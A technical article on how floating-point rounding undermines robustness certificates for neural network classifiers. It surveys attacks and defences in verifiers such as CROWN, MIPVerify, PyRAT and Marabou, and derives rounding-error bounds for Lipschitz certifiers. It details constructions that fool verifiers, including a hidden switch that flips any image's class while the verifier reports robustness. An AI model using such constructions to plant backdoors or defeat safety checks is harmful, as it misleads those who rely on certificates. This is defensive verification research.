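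CROWN proves this correctly for the real-number model. Verifiers typically merge layers whose ReLUs are always on into one linear function with precomputed weights. The running network computes the layers one at a time, so its rounding errors are different. Near the input where the last neuron should receive exactly zero, these errors can lift its output above 10^-7, and the network then predicts the first class. Jia and Rinard found such inputs for all five convolution methods.

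A winning margin of 10^-7 would look suspicious to anyone inspecting the scores. However, the designer can multiply the scores by 10^7 and clip them to the range from −2 to 2, which makes them look normal and enlarges the rounding error by the same factor. Replacing the single multiplication with several layers that each multiply by 10 would also hide the large constant.

### A certifier with no rounding errors of its own

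Murray asked whether looseness protects Lipschitz-based certifiers, another family of incomplete methods, when nobody designs the network to defeat them. These certifiers use a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast a margin can change as the input moves. If the margin at x is m(x), then the margin anywhere within distance ε is at least m(x) − Lε, so the certifier declares x robust if m(x) > Lε for every competing class.

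L is usually too large because the certifier multiplies one worst-case factor per layer. For the small network, the factors are √5 and √2, so L is about 3.16, but the margin changes by at most 2 per unit of input. At x = 1, where the margin is 1, the certifier accepts ε = 0.3 because 3.16 × 0.3 is about 0.95. It rejects ε = 0.4, although the network is also robust for that ε.

The certifier that Murray tested comes from *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025). They wrote it in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in program verifier. The certifier calculates in exact fractions, which avoids rounding, and the machine-checked proof covers the program itself, which rules out most bugs. They acknowledge that their specification describes the network in real arithmetic, whereas the network runs in floating point.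 A false certificate from this program would therefore point to rounding in the network, an effect that the experiment on MIPVerify could not isolate.

### When rounding can overturn a certificate

A short calculation shows how large the rounding errors have to be. Let m be the margin in the real-number model, m̂ the margin of the running network, and e = m̂ − m the deviation of the margin. The certifier sees only the running network's output at x, so it checks whether m̂(x) > Lε. The running network's margin at another input x′ is then

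m̂(x′) = [m̂(x) − Lε] + [Lε − (m(x) − m(x′))] − [e(x) − e(x′)].

The first bracket is the certificate's slack, the amount by which x passed the check. The second is the method's conservatism, the amount by which Lε overestimates the real fall in the margin between x and x′. Neither is negative for a certified input. The network changes its answer at x′ if the third bracket, the combined rounding error, exceeds the sum of the slack and the conservatism.

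For the small network at x = 1 with ε = 0.3, the slack is about 0.05. At x′ = 0.7 the real margin falls by 0.6, while the certifier allowed for 0.95, so the conservatism is about 0.35. Rounding would have to reduce the margin by more than a further 0.4 to overturn this certificate, which is millions of times the unit roundoff of float32.

The conservatism is much smaller at small radii. By the definition of L, the real margin changes by at most Lε in either direction, so the conservatism is at most 2Lε. It goes to zero with ε, but the rounding error does not. An input with little slack and a tiny radius should therefore be vulnerable however loose the method is.

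### Counterexamples at tiny radii

Murray's first search confirmed this on three float32 networks that Tobler and colleagues had trained for robustness on MNIST, Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Distance here is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

The search starts from a test image and uses a standard attack, DeepFool, to find a nearby point on the other side of the decision boundary. It then repeatedly halves the line between the two until it has two close points, one that the certifier declares robust at a radius equal to the distance between them and one that the running network puts in a different class. Finally, it moves the first point away from the second as long as the certificate still holds, to make the radius as large as possible.

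Murray stopped after collecting 30 counterexamples for each network. The radii ranged from about 4 × 10^-8 to 2 × 10^-6, and the certified inputs were still recognisable pictures. For the same networks, the radii were between 4 × 10^-4 and 9 × 10^-3 in float16, and between 10^-16 and 5 × 10^-15 in float64. The radii therefore grow roughly in proportion to the format's unit roundoff.

These results disprove the general claim that the certifier's conservatism makes its certificates sound for the deployed network, but they have little practical significance for float32 images. Cameras and image files normally store each colour value as one of 256 levels, so two different images are at least 1/255 (about 0.004) apart. That is around 2,000 times the largest float32 radius in the search.

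### Ordinary images at standard radii

The second search covered only cases that a user of the certifier might encounter. The certified input x had to be an unmodified test image, x′ had to be an image with 8-bit colour values, and the radius had to be the one Tobler and colleagues had used to evaluate the network: 0.3 for MNIST, 0.25 for Fashion MNIST and 0.141 for CIFAR-10.

For every certified test image, Murray ran a gradient attack of 200 steps with five restarts and rounded each point to the nearest 8-bit image. If rounding moved an image outside the region, the program shifted the most altered pixels back one level at a time until the image was inside again. The float32 network then classified the image. The certifier had accepted 9,574, 8,365 and 4,612 of the 10,000 test images in each of the three datasets, respectively, and the search did not refute any of these certificates.

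Murray then let an adversary choose the weights. The modified networks add a large constant B to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtract its effect in the output layer. In real arithmetic the addition and subtraction cancel, apart from a small side effect. B keeps all of those ReLUs on, so they pass some negative values that the original network would have replaced with zero.

In float32 the cancellation is much less exact. Near one million, neighbouring float32 numbers are 1/16 apart, so a neuron that should output 1,000,000.70 outputs 1,000,000.6875 instead. Multiplying and adding these large numbers in the output layer introduces further errors. Subtracting the constant restores the small original signal but does not remove the errors. Murray reports that the deviation becomes about a million times larger.

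The certifier's calculation hardly changes, because L describes differences between outputs, where a constant cancels. The certifier still certified 9,549 MNIST images, but the same search now found counterexamples on all three networks.

| Network | Radius | Added constant B | Certificates refuted | Share of certified images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1,000,000 | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 3,000,000 | 204 | 2.5% |
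| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 4,000,000 | 370 | 7.9% |

The MNIST network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the other two lost less than two percentage points. The counts are lower bounds, because the attack can miss counterexamples.

The theorem that Dafny checked doesn't strictly cover the modified networks, because the specification by Tobler and colleagues describes networks without biases and the attack works by adding them. This doesn't weaken the result much, since the same mathematical argument holds with biases, and the three researchers call the extension straightforward.

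### Does the gap matter for honestly trained networks?

There is a good case that the gap between real-number proofs and actual execution doesn't matter in practice, at least in float32. Murray attacked more than 22,000 certificates at standard radii and refuted none. The counterexamples on unmodified networks require radii far below the smallest difference between two stored images. Jia and Rinard's counterexamples require a brightness tuned to about one part in ten million, which an image file with 256 levels can't represent. The other counterexamples depend on an adversary who designs the weights, and a bias of one million is easy to notice.

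The slack condition explains why the certificates held. For most test images, the float32 errors are tiny compared with the slack and the conservatism. Murray accepts that a real-number certifier is sound "in this practical sense" for these models, inputs and radii.

The most important part of this argument is that the rounding errors are small, and the certifier never checks this. The original and modified MNIST networks have the same Lipschitz constants and nearly the same margins and accuracy, and the certifier accepts almost the same number of images for both. Someone who sees only its output cannot tell which network has false certificates. Inspecting the weights would expose this particular attack, but Jia and Rinard showed how to spread a large constant over several layers. A general test for harmful weights would amount to a bound on the rounding error.

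The favourable evidence is also narrow, since it comes from three fully connected networks in float32 with a conservative method. A complete verifier is not conservative, so only the smallest margin in the region protects its certificates against errors. In float16, the radii of the first search reached 0.009, more than twice the smallest distance between two 8-bit images. Some inputs, such as sensor measurements, do not come in 256 levels.

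Jia and Rinard reject the idea of verifying a slightly larger region than the one claimed, such as proving robustness at 0.1 and promising it only at 0.09999. Nothing guarantees that the extra allowance is large enough, and an adversary can scale the scores to make the errors as large as necessary. The allowance probably helps for an honestly trained network, but choosing its size still requires a bound on the rounding error. Murray built a certifier around such a bound, and it rejects every certificate that the two searches refuted.

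### Making a counterexample credible

Because these counterexamples depend on differences in the seventh or eighth digit, an error in the test can easily produce a spurious one. Both inputs should be stored in the format the deployed network receives, with values in the permitted range. Every later check should use these stored numbers, because a search often works in higher precision, and rounding its result can move a point out of the region or back across the boundary.

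The tester should then run both x and x′ in the deployed runtime, with the same library, hardware and batch size. Both runs are needed because the claim is that the two inputs receive the same class, and rounding can affect either result. Murray ran the networks in NumPy, after checking that it followed the standard rules for floating point, and avoided TensorFlow because its float32 execution replaces subnormal numbers with zero. The counterexamples therefore apply to the NumPy execution, and anyone deploying the networks in TensorFlow would have to run the pairs again. If a machine's results vary between runs, the tester should also repeat the test and report how often the violation occurs.

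The distance between the inputs needs to be computed in exact arithmetic. Suppose ε is 0.1, one pixel is 0 in x, and the same pixel in x′ is the float32 number closest to 0.1. That number is about 0.1000000015, so x′ is outside the region, but a float32 comparison would round ε to the same number and treat the two as equal. Jia and Rinard guarded against this by requiring their distance condition to hold in both float32 and float64, since the solver used float64. A Euclidean distance involves thousands of squares and a square root, which create many more chances for rounding error. Murray calculated the sum of squares in exact fractions and compared it with ε², which avoids the square root.

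The certificate also needs checking. Murray repeated the certifier's test for every x, using the exact constants from its output, separately from the program that had found the pair.

Evaluating the real-number model on x and x′ in exact fractions can identify the cause. If the model gives them different classes, the verifier's proof was wrong, through a bug or the verifier's own rounding. If the model gives them the same class and only the running network separates them, rounding in the network is responsible. The cause affects what needs repair, since other attacks target a solver's arithmetic or the radius that a certifier computes, and those call for changes to the verifier.

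### Tolerances in the verification competition

The annual verification competition must judge many such cases. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. When tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a counterexample, which the organisers run themselves.

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another, a problem they had not come across in earlier years. They published two sets of results, one that required an exact violation and one that accepted a counterexample within 10^-6 of a violation. The number of answers counted as wrong in the main track rose from 62 to 495.

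| Tool | Wrong answers, no tolerance | Wrong answers, tolerance of 10^-6 |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

The increase consists entirely of proofs that counted as correct under the strict rule, and 382 of the 433 came from SobolBox. The winner, α,β-CROWN, lost none. Some of the 433 proofs may still be correct. If the smallest margin in a region is 0.0000005, a proof of robustness is correct, but an input with that margin also passes as a counterexample under the looser rule. The choice of rule only swapped fifth and sixth place in the ranking, as Wu (2025) told participants on the organisers' behalf in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*.

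The 2026 rules now require the input to satisfy its constraints exactly, and the organisers run it in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime. Ladner and colleagues explain that relaxing the constraints changes the problem, so two opposite answers can both count as correct.

| Result of the reference run | Points | Can overturn another tool's proof |
|---|---|---|
| Exact violation | 10 | Yes |
| Within 10^-4 of a violation | 10 | No |
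| Neither, or input outside the region | −150 | No |

This compromise is sensible because a tool doesn't lose points when its hardware rounds differently, and a near miss can no longer discredit a correct proof. The fixed tolerance has a weakness, though, because the scale of a network's scores is arbitrary. Before Jia and Rinard rescaled the scores of the network they built for CROWN, its whole margin was 10^-7, so any input in the region would have earned full points as a counterexample. The reference run also uses the CPU of the machine type each team chose, so the same input could still get different verdicts for different teams.

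A more basic problem is that most tools prove properties of the real-number model, but the organisers test those properties on a floating-point run. If a rival submitted a pair like those of Jia and Rinard and the reference run reproduced the violation, a tool would lose 150 points even though its real-number proof was correct.

The query language that Roy and colleagues designed can separate the two questions, and every benchmark in the 2026 main track had a version written in that language. If a query declares its numbers to be float32, running the network is the appropriate test, provided everyone agrees on the runtime. If it declares them to be real, the organisers could evaluate the submitted input in exact fractions. For a ReLU network this requires only additions, multiplications and comparisons, and for a single input it takes far less computation than the original proof.

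## Keeping rounding errors out of the verifier's own calculations

Rounding errors in the verifier can produce certificates that would be false even if the network ran in exact arithmetic. Tobler and colleagues found an example with a tiny network and an earlier Lipschitz-based certifier by Leino, Wang and Fredrikson. The network has one input x and two scores, wx and −wx, where w is the smallest normal float32 number, about 1.2 × 10^-38. Its answer changes at x = 0, so it is not robust there at any positive radius. The correct Lipschitz constant of the margin is 2w, but the certifier computed 0, as if the margin never changed, and certified every output at every radius.

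Nobody would deploy that network, but the same kind of failure also occurs in verifiers that people use, on networks that do something useful.

### A large number absorbs a small one

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) attacked MIPVerify, the complete verifier that uses a mixed-integer solver. They built networks whose answer depends on a 1 in a sum with much larger terms. If the 1 is added to a number such as 2^54 before the large terms cancel, rounding removes it. The deployed network adds the terms in an order that keeps the 1, but the solver loses it. MIPVerify's proof is therefore false for both the real-number model and the deployed network.

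In tests on 8,500 variants of a small network, MIPVerify always reported that no permitted input would change the class, whether it used Gurobi, CPLEX or the open-source solver GLPK. Such an input existed for every variant. The large weight was then spread over 20 or 50 layers so that no single weight looked suspicious. MIPVerify was still wrong with all three solvers on over 90% of these networks at the smallest size of the large weight, and on all of them at larger sizes.

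The same component can act as a hidden switch in a useful network. Zombori and colleagues added one to an MNIST classifier, so that slightly brightening one corner pixel changes the predicted class of any image. At radius 0.1, MIPVerify reported an error rate of 4.38% under attack, the same as for the original network, although the correct rate was 100%.

The proposed defence changes every weight at random by up to one part in a billion before verification. The two large weights then no longer cancel exactly, and they leave a remainder of around ten million, so large that it doesn't matter whether the solver loses a 1 to rounding. The remainder permanently turns the switch off in about half the cases, and in the rest the switch still works but the verifier can detect it.

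Such a change has little effect on an ordinary network. The original classifier's accuracy stayed at 98.11%, and MIPVerify's verdict was the same for every test image. For a perturbed network whose switch still worked, MIPVerify detected the switch on 98.3% of the test images. Larger perturbations made detection less reliable, and the rate was only 75.85% at one part in a thousand. Zombori and colleagues suggest repeating the test with new random perturbations, or approving the perturbed network instead of the one submitted.

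The defence removes one delicate cancellation but doesn't make the solver's arithmetic more reliable. The researchers expect other numerical attacks to be possible. They also reject the alternative of running the solver in higher precision, because a designer could then exploit a rounding error that occurs in the network but not in the solver.

### Certified radii that come out too large

Some certifiers return a radius instead of a yes or no. For a linear classifier that decides by the sign of w·x + b, the exact distance from x to the decision boundary is

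R = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

If rounding makes the computed radius R even slightly too large, the certified region crosses the decision boundary. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched the thin part of the region beyond the boundary for inputs that the model assigns to the other class. They started from unmodified test images, whereas Jia and Rinard had to adjust the brightness of theirs.

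Computing the distance between two inputs also involves rounding, so Jin and colleagues used two criteria for whether that distance is within the certified radius. The loose one checks the ordinary floating-point distance, and the strict one checks a guaranteed upper bound on the true distance.

| Certification method | Classifier | Success, loose criterion | Success, strict criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
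| Exact formula | Random linear classifiers | About 50% | About 5% |
| Exact formula | 45 linear classifiers for pairs of digits | Up to 23.24% | Up to 0.16% |
| β-CROWN | Network with one hidden node | 2.6% | Not tested |
| Mixed-integer solver | 100 hidden nodes, hidden-layer weights forced to be positive | 60.76% | Not tested |
| Mixed-integer solver | 100 hidden nodes, ordinary training | 15.83% | Not tested |
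| Randomized smoothing | MNIST classifiers | Up to 21.11% | Not tested |

Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and certifies a radius with a small chance of error, here 0.1%. For β-CROWN and the mixed-integer solver, the researchers first found an input of another class, then ran the verifier on a radius equal to that input's distance from the original. The percentages are the share of these tests in which the verifier wrongly certified the radius.

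The strict column is better evidence about the certifiers, and its numbers are much lower. All the neural network results use the loose criterion, so they mix errors in the verifier with errors in the measured distance, and possibly with rounding in the network. They refute the claim that no such input exists, but 15.83% is not an estimate of how often the solver itself was wrong.

Subtracting a small constant from every radius is no more reliable than verifying a slightly larger region. Jin and colleagues used deliberately extreme values to produce a linear classifier whose computed radius was wrong by about 1,000.

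They propose computing the radius in interval arithmetic with outward rounding instead, and certifying only the lower end of the final interval. This cut the attack's success rate to zero on the random linear classifiers under both criteria. They did not test the repair on neural networks. In principle, it works for any method whose operations all have sound interval versions, but a commercial mixed-integer solver does not provide interval versions of its calculations.

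### Outward rounding in a full verifier

PyRAT, a neural network verifier from the French research organisation CEA, uses outward rounding, as Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall explain in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024).

In the small example network, rounding to nearest overstated the smallest margin. Rounding down instead gives a lower edge of 0.599999964 and a margin of 0.199999928, which is safe because it is just below the true margin of 0.2.

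The main drawback is slower analysis. PyRAT's sound mode runs only on the CPU, and users can switch it off for speed. Tsao and Talbot, in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, explain that PyRAT's GPU version relies on PyTorch, which gives a program no control over the direction of rounding. A lower bound can therefore come out too high, which invalidates the guarantee.

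PyRAT's entry in the competition report by Kaulen and colleagues mentions both floating-point soundness and fast GPU computation for larger ReLU networks, but a user can't have both in the same run. Anyone relying on a PyRAT proof needs to know which mode produced it.

The obstacle is PyTorch rather than the GPU. Tsao and Talbot's own solver, JET, performs outward-rounded interval arithmetic on a GPU. It splits the input region into boxes and discards those that cannot contain a counterexample. It stops splitting when a box is narrower than 10^-6, so it leaves some questions undecided.

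Tsao and Talbot also warn that tools that round outward while propagating bounds may lose the guarantee this provides when they pass the hard cases to a mixed-integer solver. RefinePoly works this way. In a preliminary test, Zombori and colleagues found that it declared 33 of 980 images safe on their network with the hidden switch, although none of them were.

### Safe bounds from an inexact solver

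A verifier can still use a fast floating-point solver if it does not assume the solver's answer is correct. Neumaier and Shcherbina published a method for this in 2004 that uses the multipliers a linear-programming solver returns with its solution, one for each constraint.

Suppose the verifier needs the smallest value of 3x, where 7x ≥ 1 and x lies between 0 and 1. Multiplying the constraint by 3/7 gives 3x ≥ 3/7, so the minimum is 0.42857 to five digits. An inexact solver might return the multiplier 0.4286 and report 0.4286 as the minimum, which is too high. But multiplying the constraint by 0.4286 gives a true statement:

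3.0002x ≥ 0.4286, and so 3x ≥ 0.4286 − 0.0002x.

Since x is at most 1, 3x is at least 0.4284. This bound is slightly low but correct, even though the solver was wrong.

In general, the solver minimises c·x subject to Ax ≥ b, and returns multipliers y. If no multiplier is negative, every permitted x satisfies

c·x ≥ y·b + (c − Aᵀy)·x.

The verifier sets any negative multiplier to zero, bounds the last term using the known range of each variable, and rounds this short calculation outward. The result is a valid lower bound even if the solver returns poor multipliers, though they make the bound looser.

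The correction adds little computation, but it requires a finite range for every variable, and wide ranges magnify the leftover term. A complete verifier must also repeat the correction in every branch of its search, and any simplification or extra constraint the solver introduces must be safe against rounding errors too. This is hard to ensure from outside a commercial solver because, as Zombori and colleagues point out, such solvers apply many heuristics, typically proprietary, that determine which calculations they perform.

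### Proofs for a separate checker

Another approach allows rounding errors in the verifier's calculations but requires the verifier to produce a proof that a simpler program can check. Isac and colleagues added proof production to Marabou, the successor of Reluplex, in 2022.

For the small network at x = 1 with radius 0.4, Marabou would have to rule out any input with a margin of 0 or less. It can split the problem on the second node. If the node is off, the margin is 2x − 1, so a violation requires 2x ≤ 1. Doubling the input condition x ≥ 0.6 gives 2x ≥ 1.2, and together these imply 1.2 ≤ 1, which is impossible. If the node is on, x is at least 1, but a violation requires x ≤ 0, so this case is impossible too.

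The proof consists of the case split and the multipliers that produce each contradiction. Finding them may take a long floating-point search, but checking them takes only multiplication, addition and comparison. If slightly inaccurate multipliers keep the terms from cancelling exactly, the checker can bound the remainder using the variables' ranges, much as Neumaier and Shcherbina's method does.

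On the ACAS Xu networks, Isac and colleagues reported that Marabou produced proofs in almost all cases with little extra work. But a proof grows with the number of case splits, which can be enormous for a larger network. Their checker was a C++ program that used floating point, so rounding errors could have affected it as well as the verifier. Desmartin and colleagues later wrote a checker in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. This checker calculates exactly, and they proved that it accepts only correct proofs.

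A checker verifies a proof only against the query it receives, so if the software translated the network file into the wrong query, the checker could accept a valid proof about a different network.

### Exact fractions

The certifier by Tobler and colleagues calculates in exact fractions. Square roots are usually not fractions, so the program computes upper bounds on them instead. To approximate √x, it starts from a number r that is too large and repeatedly replaces it with (r + x/r)/2. For x = 2, starting from 2, this gives 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.41422, all above the true root. On the tiny network on which the earlier certifier failed, the program computed a Lipschitz constant of about 7 × 10^-12, which is safe because it overestimates the correct value of 2.4 × 10^-38.

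Exact arithmetic would not have been enough to repair the earlier certifier, which is a good argument for also proving the program correct. The certifier estimated the norm of each layer's weight matrix by the power method, which approaches the norm from below, so stopping after finitely many steps can give too small a value. It also had a bug that distorted the norms of layers with small weights. Tobler and colleagues rescaled the weights of an ordinary MNIST network to trigger the bug, and the certifier then reported that 98.42% of test images were correctly classified and robust at radius 1.58. An attack found counterexamples for 8,682 of the 10,000 images.

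Guarding against rounding errors loses the new certifier hardly any certificates. It certified 95.74% of the MNIST test images, compared with 95.76% for the earlier one on the same network. The slow step is computing the matrix norms, which took 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 network. This is done only once per network, and certifying an output then takes about 8 milliseconds.

### Bounding a matrix norm in float64

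Murray eliminated most of this computing time by returning to floating point for the heaviest calculations and tracking their rounding errors. These calculations find the spectral norm ‖M‖₂ of each weight matrix M, the largest factor by which M can lengthen a vector. The certifier multiplies these norms to get its Lipschitz constants, and Murray's bounds on the network's own rounding error also use them, so the computed value must never be below the true norm.

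The Frobenius norm ‖M‖_F, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is easy to compute and never smaller than the spectral norm, but it is too loose a bound to use directly. On Murray's networks it overestimated each hidden layer's spectral norm by a factor of 4 to 16, and multiplying these factors across the layers would have left no certificates.

Gram iteration, which Tobler and colleagues also used, tightens the bound. It replaces a matrix A with AᵀA, whose spectral norm is the square of A's. Repeating this makes the largest singular value dominate the others, which brings the Frobenius norm closer, in relative terms, to the spectral norm. Taking one square root per iteration at the end converts the result into a bound on the spectral norm of A.

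Let M have 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its spectral norm is 2. Its Frobenius norm is √5, about 2.236. After one round, the diagonal is 4 and 1, and the bound is the square root of √17, about 2.031. The bound falls to about 2.001 after two rounds and 2.000002 after three.

In float64, every round introduces errors that could push the result below the true norm. Murray's version therefore works as follows, starting with A = M:

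1. Compute AᵀA in float64 and call the result N. The standard error formula for sums of products gives a bound ξ on how far N is from the exact product. It is roughly p·u·‖A‖_F², where p is the number of rows of A, plus a minute allowance for subnormal numbers. For 3,072 rows, p·u is about 3.4 × 10^-13.
2. Compute an upper bound c on the Frobenius norm of N, and divide N by c in exact fractions. This stops the entries from growing until they overflow.
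3. Round the divided matrix back to float64, and compute an upper bound t on the change. The rounded matrix becomes the new A.
4. Store c and the round's total error, δ = t + ξ/c. The product error is divided by c because it arose before the rescaling.
5. After the last round, compute an upper bound s on the Frobenius norm of the final matrix. Then go back through the rounds in reverse order, each time replacing s with an upper bound on √(c(s + δ)).

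The last step is valid because, in each round, the exact product AᵀA differs from c times the next matrix by at most cδ in norm. If the next matrix's norm is at most s, then the norm of AᵀA is at most c(s + δ), and the norm of A is at most √(c(s + δ)).

The error tracking is easier to follow on a machine that keeps only two decimals. In the example, the first product has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, with no error. Dividing by c = 4.2 gives 0.9524 and 0.2381, which round to 0.95 and 0.24. The rounding changes the matrix by less than 0.0031, and the Frobenius norm of the rounded matrix is less than 0.98. These limits add to 0.9831, so the bound after one round is √(4.2 × 0.9831), or about 2.032. Exact arithmetic gave 2.031, so rounding raises the bound by 0.001 and leaves it safely above 2.

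The multiplication can use ordinary rounding to nearest, which is a practical advantage over outward rounding. The classical error formula holds for any order of addition, so the program does not need to control how a library groups the terms. If a result overflows, the program does not certify.

| Network | Exact fractions (Tobler and colleagues) | Float64 with tracked errors (Murray) |
|---|---|---|
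| MNIST | 17 minutes | 5.5 seconds |
| Fashion MNIST | 20 minutes | 10.3 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 | 19 hours | 19.5 seconds |

Murray puts the exact CIFAR-10 computation at tens of hours. The two columns come from different laptops, but hardware explains little of a gap this large. Part of the speedup on CIFAR-10 comes from iterating on whichever of MᵀM and MMᵀ is smaller, which works because a matrix and its transpose have the same spectral norm. For the input layer, the smaller matrix has 512 rows instead of 3,072, which reduces the time from minutes to seconds. The tracked errors have almost no effect on the bounds, which agree with the exact ones to within 3.5 parts in 10^11 for every layer.

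The faster method has a weaker guarantee about its code. Murray proved the algorithm correct in the Rocq theorem prover, but the experiments used a separate Python implementation that has no such proof. Its outputs matched those of the verified certifier on all three image networks, but it could still have a bug that those networks do not trigger.

### Exact proofs about networks that round

Even a correct proof about the real-number model does not account for rounding when the network runs, which is why Murray could refute certificates from the exact certifier by Tobler and colleagues. A verifier free of rounding errors would have caught the hidden switch that MIPVerify missed, but only because that network happened to add its terms in the order that preserved the 1. If the network added them in the other order, the exact proof would not describe what the machine computes. Tobler and colleagues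 suggest dealing with this difference by bounding the network's floating-point error.

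## Bounding the rounding error of a floating-point network

To extend a real-number proof to a floating-point network, a certifier has to bound the deviation at every input in the region, not just at the input it certifies. Murray derived such a bound for Lipschitz-based certification. It uses only a few numbers per layer, which makes it a good example of how rounding errors build up.

### One operation and one dot product

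With the small absolute error of subnormal results written as η, the error formula for one operation that does not overflow is

fl(x ∘ y) = (x ∘ y)(1 + δ) + η,

where fl(·) stands for the computed value and |δ| is at most u. For additions η is zero, because a sum that falls in the subnormal range is always exactly representable.

A node in a network computes a dot product, w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ. The machine rounds each product once. Each product then takes part in some of the additions, and every addition rounds again. If the machine adds from left to right, the first product goes through all n − 1 additions and the last through only one. No order can put a product through more than n − 1, because adding n numbers in pairs takes n − 1 additions altogether. Each product therefore collects at most n factors of the form 1 + δ. Leaving η aside, the computed value is

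w₁z₁(1 + θ₁) + … + wₙzₙ(1 + θₙ), where every |θ| ≤ γₙ = (1 + u)^n − 1.

The order of addition affects the individual θs but not their limit γₙ, so the bound holds for every order, including one that changes from run to run. When n·u is small, γₙ is close to n·u, so for 784 terms in float32 it is about 0.0000467. Murray's machine-checked proof covers only left-to-right addition, and the textbook argument above extends the bound to other orders.

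The total error is at most γₙ times the sum of the absolute values of the products. This bound does not shrink when products of opposite sign cancel in the result, which makes it pessimistic but also safe where interval arithmetic was not. For 2^53 + 1 + 1 in float64, the formula for two additions allows an error of slightly more than 2, which covers the result of either order of addition.

### Why rounding needs a separate term

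A certifier cannot avoid a separate rounding term by using a Lipschitz constant for the floating-point network itself, because rounding can make the output jump when the input barely changes. For example, the expression (2^24 + x) − 2^24 equals x in real arithmetic, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. In float32, x = 1 gives 0, because the tie rule rounds 2^24 + 1 down to 2^24. The next float32 number, 1 + 2^-23, gives 2, because the sum is just above the halfway point and rounds up.

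The output is a step function, so it has no Lipschitz constant on the real line, because two inputs on either side of a step can be arbitrarily close while their outputs stay a fixed distance apart. Distinct float32 inputs have a minimum spacing, so for them the ratio of output change to input change has a maximum. In this example the maximum is at least 2 divided by 2^-23, or about 17 million, and a certifier that used it would reject everything.

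Murray therefore keeps the Lipschitz constant of the real-number model and adds a separate allowance for rounding.

### Following the error through the layers

Take one layer with weight matrix W, biases b and n inputs. Let z be the vector that the layer would receive in real arithmetic and d the deviation from earlier layers, so the machine actually works with z + d. By the dot-product formula, it computes

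(W + ΔW)(z + d) + b,

followed by the rounding of the bias addition. Each entry of ΔW is at most γₙ times the size of the corresponding entry of W. Subtracting the exact value, Wz + b, leaves Wd + ΔW(z + d), plus the error of the bias addition.

The term Wd is the old deviation passed through the weights, and its length is at most the spectral norm ‖W‖ times the length of d. The term ΔW(z + d) is new error. Because the entries of ΔW can have any signs, the bound for this term uses the norm of |W|, the matrix of absolute values, which can be considerably larger than ‖W‖. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) has norm about 1.41, but its matrix of absolute values has norm 2.

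Adding the bias rounds every entry once more. This replaces γₙ with

κₙ = (1 + u)^(n+1) − 1.

ReLU contributes nothing, because it does not round and never moves two numbers further apart.

Now let r be an upper bound on the length of z, and D an upper bound on the length of d, for all inputs in the region. Apart from a minute allowance for subnormal numbers, the bounds after the layer are:

new r = ‖W‖ r + ‖b‖

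new D = (‖W‖ + κₙ ‖|W|‖) D + κₙ ‖|W|‖ r + u ‖b‖

The calculation starts with r = ‖x‖ + ε and D = 0. The deviation D is zero because the certificate covers only inputs that the machine can represent exactly. In float32 the factor in front of D is close to ‖W‖, so a layer passes on the old error roughly as it would any small change in its input. The rounding error that the layer adds is proportional to r, the size of the values it handles.

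### Checking for overflow along the way

None of this is valid if a result overflows, so the certifier has to rule that out for the whole region. For a node with weights w, the absolute values of the products add up to at most ‖w‖(r + D), by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If

‖w‖(r + D)(1 + γₙ) + |b|,

plus the subnormal allowance, is below the largest finite number of the format, the node's value is finite. Murray also checks that no single product can overflow.

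Each layer's overflow check uses the previous layer's deviation bound, and the layer's own deviation bound is valid only if that check passes. The certifier therefore alternates between checking for overflow and bounding the deviation, one layer at a time. This isn't circular, because the deviation at the input is zero and the first check needs no earlier result. If a check fails, the certifier issues no certificate.

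### The condition for a certificate

For the output layer, what matters is the error in the margin. Let w and w′ be the output weights of the predicted class and a competing class, b and b′ their biases, and s the norm of |w| + |w′|. The computed margin differs from the real one by at most

E = (‖w − w′‖ + κₙ s) D + κₙ s r + u(|b| + |b′|),

again with a minute allowance for subnormals. The old deviation D affects both scores, so only the difference between the rows passes it on. The new rounding errors depend on the sum of the absolute rows, because the machine rounds the two scores separately and their errors need not cancel.

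The certifier can observe the computed margin m̂(x) at the input x. It needs to show that the computed margin m̂(x′) is positive at every other input x′ in the region, and it gets there in three steps:

1. The real margin at x is at least m̂(x) − E_x, where E_x is the error bound at x alone, calculated with r starting from ‖x‖.
2. The real margin at x′ is lower than that by at most Lε, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the real-number margin.
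3. The computed margin at x′ is lower still by at most E_region, calculated with r starting from ‖x‖ + ε.

The certificate is therefore valid if, for every competing class,

m̂(x) − Lε − E_x − E_region > 0.

The error appears twice because the argument switches from floating-point to real arithmetic at x and back at x′. L only has to be valid inside the region. A constant for that region alone could be tighter than one for the whole network, but the certifier would have to recompute it for every input. Murray uses one global constant per pair of classes, so certification takes only milliseconds.

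### A worked example

An example network has 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 ReLU nodes, and no biases. The input x has length 9.7 and ε is 0.3. The first weight matrix has norm 2, and the matrix of its entries' absolute values has norm 6. The output rows of the two leading classes differ by a vector of length 1.5, and the sum of their entrywise absolute values has length 3.

The Lipschitz constant of the margin is at most 2 × 1.5 = 3, so the Lipschitz term Lε is 0.9. A certifier that ignored rounding would accept any margin above 0.9.

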